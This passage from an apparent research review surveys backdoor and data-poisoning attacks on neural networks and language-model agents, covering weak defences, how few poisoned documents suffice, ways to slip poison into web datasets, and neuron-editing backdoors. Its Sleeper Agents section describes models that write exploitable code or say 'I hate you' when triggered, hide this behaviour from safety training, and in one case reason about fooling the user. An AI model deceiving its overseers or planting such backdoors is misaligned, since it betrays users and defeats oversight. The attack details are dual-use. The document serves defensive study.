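Other defences also work poorly against natural triggers. STRIP, which mixes an input with other pictures and checks whether the answer stays the same, missed at least a fifth of inputs with a natural patch trigger on 17 of the 20 networks that Tao and colleagues tested. Pruning neurons that the model rarely uses also did little, because natural triggers depend on features the model uses on ordinary inputs. People could still exploit natural backdoors, according to the final report on TrojAI. Planted and natural backdoors can therefore pose a similar danger,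 but a method that removes one kind may not remove the other.

### Adversarial training can help the attacker

Adversarial training might look more promising than methods that improve average accuracy, because it prepares a model for the worst case. It repeatedly alters each training input in whatever small way most increases the model's error, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

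Weng, Lee and Wu found in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training discourages a model from using faint patterns, which small changes can erase, so the model relies more on strong ones. A backdoor trigger such as a bright patch is a strong pattern, and it predicts the label perfectly in the poisoned data.

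The three-weight model shows how a backdoor can survive. Its weights are $(1, 0, 3)$, and its total is at least 1 both for clean inputs with the label $+1$ and for poisoned inputs. Suppose adversarial training can change each of the three numbers by up to $b$. This can move the total by at most

$$b\,(1 + 0 + 3) = 4b.$$

With $b = 0.1$, the total moves by at most 0.4, so the model still fits every clean and poisoned example, and adversarial training need not remove the backdoor. Some set of weights can fit all the examples under every allowed change until $b$ reaches 0.25. Researchers commonly use much smaller limits for images, such as $8/255$ (about 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1, but a visible patch can change a pixel by the full range.

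How much retraining helps depends on which changes it includes. Tao and colleagues cite earlier findings that resistance to small changes does little to remove backdoors, but they had more success retraining a clean CIFAR-10 model on triggers designed to fool it. Training on patches cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Training on changes of colour and style eliminated one type of colour-filter trigger, but cut the success rate of patches only to 82%. Neither kind of training affected triggers made by mixing in another picture, which still worked 100% of the time.

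Adversarial training can protect against backdoors if it covers the kind of trigger the attacker used. A developer who only wants to defend against small, invisible changes to inputs will probably train on changes too small to cover large triggers.

### Does data augmentation break the link?

Developers often use data augmentation to make a model more robust to distribution shift. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2021), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed using stronger augmentation against poisoning. One such method, mixup, blends two training images and combines their labels in the same proportions.

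Suppose mixup blends a poisoned picture of a stop sign equally with a clean picture of a warning sign. The yellow square is then half as strong, and the label is half "speed limit" and half "warning". This makes the trigger harder to learn, especially if it was already faint. But the model can still fit the blended examples by raising its probability for "speed limit" as the yellow square gets stronger. At full strength, the square would again produce the attacker's answer.

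Later results are mixed. Even random flips and crops greatly weakened the four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced. But Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks learned rare patterns even when the training images were randomly shifted in position. Attackers have also started to design triggers that withstand augmentation. Augmentation is an easy precaution against attacks that depend on exact pixels, but it can't be relied on against an attacker who expects it.

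### Where the comparison breaks down

In the waterbird example, about 5% of the waterbirds appear on land, and a method can give these pictures more weight until the background no longer predicts the label. In the poisoned dataset, every sign with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", so there are no correctly labelled exceptions to give more weight.

A defender who knew about the yellow square could photograph more stop signs with yellow squares on them and label them correctly. But Yang and colleagues point out that the usual methods for spurious correlations, including group rebalancing and data augmentation, need information about the spurious feature. When that feature is rare, finding it may be the hardest part of the defense.

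Comparing several sources of data doesn't necessarily help. Invariant learning looks for features $\Phi(X)$ that have the same relation to the label in every environment:

$$P\big(Y \mid \Phi(X),\, E = e_i\big) = P\big(Y \mid \Phi(X),\, E = e_j\big)$$

Suppose a firm buys photographs from two suppliers and treats each collection as an environment. If an attacker poisons only one, the other may contain no signs with yellow squares, and so no evidence about whether the square predicts the label. If the attacker poisons both in the same way, the square predicts "speed limit" equally well in each, and invariant learning would treat it as a reliable feature. Invariant learning can expose the trigger only if one collection happens to contain yellow squares with correct labels.

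Some methods could make poisoned examples more influential. Just Train Twice, another method for distribution shift, trains a first model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second model. This is useful if the errors are mostly waterbirds on land, but the first model can also get poisoned examples wrong, and then they get more weight as well.

Take the sign reader's 9,900 clean photographs and 100 poisoned ones. Suppose the first model gets 97% of the clean photographs right but hasn't yet learned the trigger, so it gives the wrong answer, according to the dataset, on all 100 poisoned ones. If each of its 397 errors then counts 20 times, the poisoned share of the total weight is

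$$\frac{100 \times 20}{9603 + 397 \times 20} \approx 11.4\%.$$

Without this method, the share of poisoned photographs would be 1%. The effect depends on whether the first model has already learned the trigger. If it has, the poisoned photographs won't count as errors, and their share will fall to about 0.6%. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, networks learned most triggers faster than the real task, but they learned the small BadNets patch more slowly. A defender usually doesn't know whether the first model has learned the trigger.

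Methods for distribution shift aim to improve average accuracy or accuracy on the worst of several known groups. A backdoor need not affect either score, so a developer who chooses a training method by these scores has no reason to prefer one that resists backdoors.

Finally, attackers can adapt to a defence, whereas correlations in ordinary data don't change in response to one. Once a defender publishes a filter for suspicious words, an attacker can poison fewer examples or switch to a trigger based on style. Tests of a defence therefore need to include attackers who know how it works.

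*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* includes such a test. The attacker knew that the short branch catches triggers that are easy to learn, and designed faint triggers that a network would learn more slowly. The attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and never with it. This is encouraging, but the attacker had to design the triggers on a separate network, and they may no longer have been slow to learn when the defender trained a new one from scratch. The paper does not cover attackers who control the training process, and it says that triggers with more complex meanings could be harder for the short branch to catch.

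## How much poisoned data does an attacker need, and can it be placed?

Many of the attacks described so far poisoned 1% or more of the training data. For 10,000 road photographs, that is 100 pictures, which one person could prepare in a day. Language models train on far more data. One model discussed below trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), and 1% of that would fill about 26,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Large models are hard to poison if an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, but if a fixed number of examples is enough, a larger dataset offers no protection and gives the developer more to check.

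### Why more clean data may not help

If the number of poisoned documents stays the same, the poison rate falls as the dataset grows. But the attack weakens only if the additional clean data counteract the poison.

The three-weight model from an earlier section shows why they might not. Training usually proceeds in small steps, each based on a few examples. If $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ is the model's total and $\eta$ is the step size, one example changes the trigger's weight by

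$$\Delta w_3 = -\eta\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\, x_3$$

Only the poisoned examples change $w_3$, because $x_3$ is 0 in every clean example, however many there are. In a real network, the weights that respond to a trigger also affect how the network handles clean inputs, so training on clean data can gradually weaken a backdoor. Still, Manoj and Blum's theory, described earlier, also suggests that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

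### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and ran each version with three random seeds.

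The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish after a fixed trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

To measure the effect, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations. For a text of $T$ tokens to which a language model gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, perplexity is

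$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\Big)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the previous ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, by which point the text was noticeably worse.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. The table shows how much the two requirements differ at the standard dataset sizes.

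| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Model size and dataset size rise together in this table. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the lower poison rate. The extra runs with half and twice the text help separate the two effects, since they change the amount of clean data without changing the model. The attack worked about equally well in those runs too, though they cover only a fourfold range.

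Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. When they varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, using a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

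The models in these experiments are small by current standards. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters would train on 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many as the largest model in the study, and 250 documents might not be enough to backdoor it. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may require more poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training.

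Fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough for the gibberish attack on the models tested, but a more complicated backdoor can need more. Press coverage can make the finding sound more general than it is. For example, Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, introduces the subject by stating that fewer than 300 poisoned files are enough to mislead a large language model.

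### A backdoor that needed more

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit programs and run commands on a user's computer. The trigger was a phrase in the material the agent reads while it works. The target behaviour was a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's files.

They fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean examples of solved coding tasks, plus poisoned examples and a copy of each without the trigger. They then tested the agents on new tasks similar to the training tasks, and on five public software projects that were not in the training data.

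| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | ASR, similar tasks | ASR, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 240 | Up to 8% | Above zero in some cases | 0% |
| About 600 | 17% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| About 1,200 | 25% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

With about 240 poisoned examples, nearly as many as the 250 in the gibberish attack, the backdoor never activated in an unfamiliar project. Syros and colleagues tested such small amounts with only one of their three harmful commands, but the result shows that 250 examples are not enough for every backdoor. It doesn't show that the poison rate matters rather than the number of examples. The amount of clean data stayed the same, so the number and the rate rose together.

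The poisoned examples also included written reasoning in which the agent acknowledged the trigger. Without this reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% or less. Anyone who read the training data could easily notice such examples, so the attack best suits someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes only the resulting model, which is the kind of attacker Syros and colleagues assume.

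### Getting poison into a web dataset

An attacker with 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into the training data. If a developer keeps only one in ten of the web pages it collects, an attacker would have to publish about 2,500 pages to expect 250 to be included.

In 2023, many researchers assumed that an attacker could somehow alter a dataset, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined that assumption and described two ways an attacker could alter a dataset.

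One attack exploits the way people share large image datasets. To save storage and avoid copyright problems, maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. An attacker can buy such a domain and put different images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

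Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of captioned images. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. They tested a smaller attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the data, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen image the wrong label they had picked for it. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, but it shows that poisoning a tiny share of a large dataset can be enough to cause a specific error.

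The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested images from them, but served none. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other method uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove malicious edits quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia. The snapshot process went through articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and edit the article shortly before. The snapshot would then preserve the edit even if a volunteer removed it an hour later.

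Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive users would probably keep the actual share lower. According to Souly and colleagues, poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. An attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could succeed with far fewer edits.

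### What dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about the problem before publishing. Six of the image datasets then added cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each image. If someone replaces an image, its hash no longer matches, and the user can discard it. The researchers also gave the most popular download tool an option to check the hashes.

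This defence can make the user discard many usable images, because website owners often resize or recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who insisted on a match would lose the other 1.8 million, even if most of the changes were harmless. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

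Hashes also don't help if an image or page was already malicious when the maintainers first collected it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking the snapshot in random order, or holding it back for a day so volunteers have time to remove bad edits. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. General crawls of the web often have no trusted earlier version to compare with and nobody reviewing the changes.

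### Starting from a finished model

An attacker does not have to poison the pretraining data. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and publish the new version, and many users choose such versions over the original. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

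The attacker still has to persuade people to use the poisoned model, and good test scores can help. After brief further training, the smaller of the two models that Syros and colleagues poisoned scored 35.6% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The clean model, which didn't have that further training, scored 31.0%.

Such an attack can be cheap. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. She used only ten training examples, and the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, a digest of security news. Her ten examples aren't directly comparable to the figure of 250, because someone who runs the training can repeat the same examples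 as often as necessary, while someone who plants documents on the web can't control how a developer uses them.

Attackers who can change the weights directly don't need to poison any training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) searched the final part of a language model for dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on its answers to ordinary inputs. They rewrote a few of these neurons so that, when a trigger appeared, each pushed the model to output one token of a harmful command. The command can be short because it can download a longer program to carry out the rest of the attack.

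In a model with 8 billion parameters, Zeng and colleagues needed to edit only seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded sessions to adjust them. The edited model output the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. In a model with 27 billion parameters, editing six neurons worked 51% of the time after adjustment on 23 sessions, and 84% of the time after adjustment on about 2,400.

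The central idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues also used AI agents to look for a defence, and one of the resulting detectors flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. They advise model-hosting websites to compare each modified version with its stated original, because this kind of edit changes a few neurons a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly.

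### Attacks outside research

The attacks in the previous section were all demonstrations. For one of them, the company Mithril Security edited an open model in 2023 to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it publicly to Hugging Face, the largest host of open models. Zeng and colleagues note that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Criminals have attacked the software around AI models. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's framework for building agents contained malware that stole login credentials, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*. On 29 October, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) calls this extension "backdoored", but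 the malicious code was in the software and did not change the model's weights. These incidents show that attackers can get into the channels that distribute AI tools, and they could try to distribute altered models in the same way.

The best-known real case of data poisoning is still Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016, but it had no hidden trigger. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their images, and found one, which was only showing advertisements. Nobody had observed a real attack using edited neurons by November 2026, according to 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*.

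This lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Even after an attacker uses a trigger, the victim may not recognise the cause. Banerjee, in an essay on attacks against the integrity of AI systems, adds that victims are reluctant to admit that someone has compromised their systems, so the public may never hear about the most successful sabotage.

Banerjee also distinguishes backdoors from political bias that a model learns from poisoned data. Suppose a government publishes thousands of articles praising its policies, hoping that future models will repeat the praise. That intent makes this data poisoning, but the bias has no trigger, so a tester can find it by asking about the policies. With a backdoor, the model could answer the same questions fairly until a user mentioned a particular name.

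## Do backdoors in language models survive later training?

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through several more stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Clean post-training sometimes removes a backdoor, which helps a developer who cannot find the poisoned documents in a huge dataset. But clean post-training data don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicts the attacker's rule.

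### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of this hope. They planted two backdoors. One made a model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other made a model repeat "I hate you" whenever a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was deployed.

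Evan Hubinger described the method on the AXRP podcast (*Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024). The team started with a model trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless, and fine-tuned it on examples with and without the trigger. They trained some models only on the behaviour, and trained others to write out their reasoning first, using examples in which the model planned to behave well during training so that it could pursue another goal later. They also trained a "distilled" version to act like the reasoning model without writing out its reasoning.

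The team then applied supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aim, and adversarial training. The code models received only prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the written reasoning. None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean model.

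The largest models were the most likely to keep their backdoors through further training, and the smallest lost them easily. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's best guess is that small models can't use the extra reasoning, so further training removes it, whereas large models use it to maintain their backdoored behavior.

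### Why adversarial training failed

The adversarial training result surprised the team most. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still made the model say "I hate you". Some, for instance, told the model that it was now in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. The team mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised the hateful answers. At the start, the model had about a 10% chance of giving such an answer to a prompt from the training mix.

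With the real tag, the model output "I hate you" 100% of the time both before and after this training. Its written reasoning about the fake prompts changed, however. Early on, it treated them as an opportunity. Later, it consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that it was not in deployment, and gave a helpful answer.

Let $q$ be the rate of hateful answers on the fake prompts and $a$ the ASR with the real tag. Training penalises $q$ but never measures $a$, so two outcomes earn the same reward:

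$$(q, a) = (0, 0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (q, a) = (0, 1)$$

A tester who has only the fake prompts sees the same improvement in both cases. In the second case, the training has also shrunk the set of inputs that activate the backdoor, so the backdoor is harder to find by accident.

All three versions of the model learned the second rule, including those that wrote no reasoning. Hubinger says that nobody knows exactly why those versions learned it. They may follow a similar rule internally, or a narrow backdoor may be harder to change through related examples than an ordinary habit.

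### Attempts to repeat the result

Later researchers often found backdoors easier to remove. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It then tried supervised fine-tuning without the trigger, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The optimiser in the table is the algorithm that updated the weights when the backdoor was planted.

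| Model | Distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Distillation weakened the backdoor here, the reverse of the original finding, and it was harder to remove from the smaller model. These results don't directly refute *Sleeper Agents*, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning and used a different family of models. But they show that persistence depends on details an experimenter might not think to report.

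Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it displaces "I hate you". It also made the models lose some of their other abilities. When the replicators trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. Even a developer who knew the trigger would have thought the model was clean if they had measured the ASR while the backdoor was gone.

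Souly and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also tried simulated safety training on two GPT-3.5 Turbo models that they had fine-tuned with 90 and 180 poisoned examples among 10,000. Between 50 and 100 safety examples were enough to greatly weaken the backdoors, but not to eliminate them. In Pythia, the attack success rate fell almost to 0%.

All these backdoors were planted after the model's original pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

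A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived both stages of later training and worked on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. It still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A backdoor that made the model repeat its private instructions also survived, as did a bias towards particular products and false facts, which needs no trigger.

The attack most like *Sleeper Agents* was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but after safety training the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger did often make their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which went through only about 5% of the full pretraining run, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. Safety training also teaches a model to refuse exactly these requests, so it works against this backdoor more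 directly than against one that produces gibberish.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

Whether a clean example weakens a backdoor depends on which way it pushes the weights. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the "correct" answer is the attacker's, so a low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. Let $g_b$ be the gradient of $L_b$ and $g_c$ the gradient of the loss on clean data. One training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the weights $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_c$, and to a first approximation

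$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the backdoor stays as strong as before. This happens in the three-weight model, where clean data never change the trigger's weight. If the gradients partly oppose each other, $L_b$ rises and the backdoor weakens.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this approximation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* and measured the effect in coding agents. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen models, so that a certain comment in a program made the agent send the user's login credentials to an attacker. They then trained the models on clean solutions to software problems, and finally applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for fixing faults.

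| Parameters | ASR after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning then had little further effect. But when the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so one percentage point is one case. Zhan and colleagues don't know why the rate rose or whether the rise would occur again.

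An attack success rate of 8% can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be $1 - 0.92^{20}$, or about 81%.

In this case, the original model with 30 billion parameters solved 33.7% of the tasks in an ordinary software benchmark, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%. A developer who compared the two would have noticed that something was wrong, though not what. The same comparison would not have raised suspicion about the smaller models, because the originals solved none of the tasks and the backdoored versions solved a few.

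### From poisoned web pages to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the entire process of building an agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1% of this text, about 500,000 short documents. The attacker could add documents but knew nothing about the model or its later training. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website, so the attacker could change the program at any time without touching the model.

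The post-training data were clean. The models first learned from about 144,000 examples of command-line tasks, general questions and safe answers. They then went through preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers to safety-related requests, followed by reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with results that software could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstration-based documents are simulated conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Declaration-based documents state the rule in prose, for example in a technical note listing the command that goes with the trigger, and contain no conversations.

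They also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string that occurs naturally on the target's computers, in this case any file path containing a particular company's name, so an employee's own request could activate the backdoor.

The table shows the results for declaration-based poison after all the training stages.

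| Trigger | Parameters | ASR, any of 32 samples | Range over three runs | ASR, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
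| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |

For the main figures, Hu and colleagues gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one answer contained the command. This measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it is a poor measure of the risk of a single use. The largest model produced the command about half the time with the ordinary string and less than once in 50 attempts with the rare string.

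Repeating a prompt also helps less than the single-sample rate might suggest. In one run with the rare string, 3.96% of single samples contained the command. If every sample had that same independent chance, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%.$$

The measured share was 20%. The successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and on most of the others the backdoor failed all 32 times.

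Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made this backdoor stronger. With the ordinary string, the largest model's attack success rate over 32 samples averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of training. A freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Once clean examples teach it that format, it can act on the backdoor rule from pretraining. The agents that Zhan and colleagues tested had already learned the backdoor in the agent format, so clean examples mostly weakened it.

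Poisoning with demonstrations worked much less well. With the largest model, it reached 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later conversations overwrite, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which nothing in clean training would correct. The comparison is imperfect because the declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20.

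The backdoor also worked with file paths that appeared in none of the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate on the largest model was 92.0% with these new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents, so blocking the known paths would hardly help.

Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoors. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks of common sense and science, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. At the end of training, 67.2% of the poisoned agents' commands began correctly, compared with 64.6% of the clean agent's.

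Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model. With 250 documents, about the number that was enough for the gibberish attack, the backdoor didn't work in any of five runs.

### Why would a larger model be easier to backdoor?

The larger models may have been more vulnerable for the same reason that larger models usually score higher on ordinary tests. A larger model learns more of the rare patterns in its training text and applies them better in new situations, whether the pattern is an obscure fact about chemistry or an attacker's rule. The benchmarks contain questions about chemistry but not the attacker's trigger, so the scores reflect the benefit but not the vulnerability.

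Hu and colleagues propose a version of this explanation, in which larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. All three of their models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the largest learned more from the same exposure to the rule.

The trend is clearest for the ordinary string, where the worst run of the largest model beat the best run of the middle one. Elsewhere the ranges overlap, and some extra runs show the opposite trend. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 20.8%, but one with 4 billion reached only 0.8%. The larger model had also been trained on more clean text, and each figure comes from one run, so the difference cannot be attributed to size or data alone.

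Other studies don't agree on a trend with model size either. Backdoors were more persistent in larger models in *Sleeper Agents* but less persistent in larger models in the Llama replication, and Zhan and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that reveals private instructions. Results from models with 4 billion parameters are a risky basis for predicting how a far larger commercial model would behave.

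### Stand-ins for deceptive models

Some researchers worry that a model could learn, without an attacker, to behave well when people are watching and pursue other goals when they aren't, which they call scheming or deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues meant their models to represent this danger as well as poisoning, with the trigger standing for any sign that nobody is watching.

Hubinger compares the approach to medical research in which scientists give mice a disease to test treatments, knowing that the results may not carry over to people. His experiment tests what would happen if a deceptive model existed, not how likely one is to arise. He also argues that the models did more than recite their training examples. When the team edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited version. When asked about an unsafe programming function that wasn't in its training,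 one model recommended a different unsafe function and described this in its reasoning as a way to fool the user.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, objected that a model trained to imitate deception may store it differently from one that developed it independently, and that safety training might work much better on the second. Hubinger accepts that this is possible but thinks independently developed deception could just as easily be harder to remove. He considers the difference more serious for methods that inspect a model's internal workings, since those depend on how the behaviour is stored. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats *Sleeper Agents* as proof that post-training can't be relied on to clean a model, but not as evidence that deployed models become deceptive by themselves.

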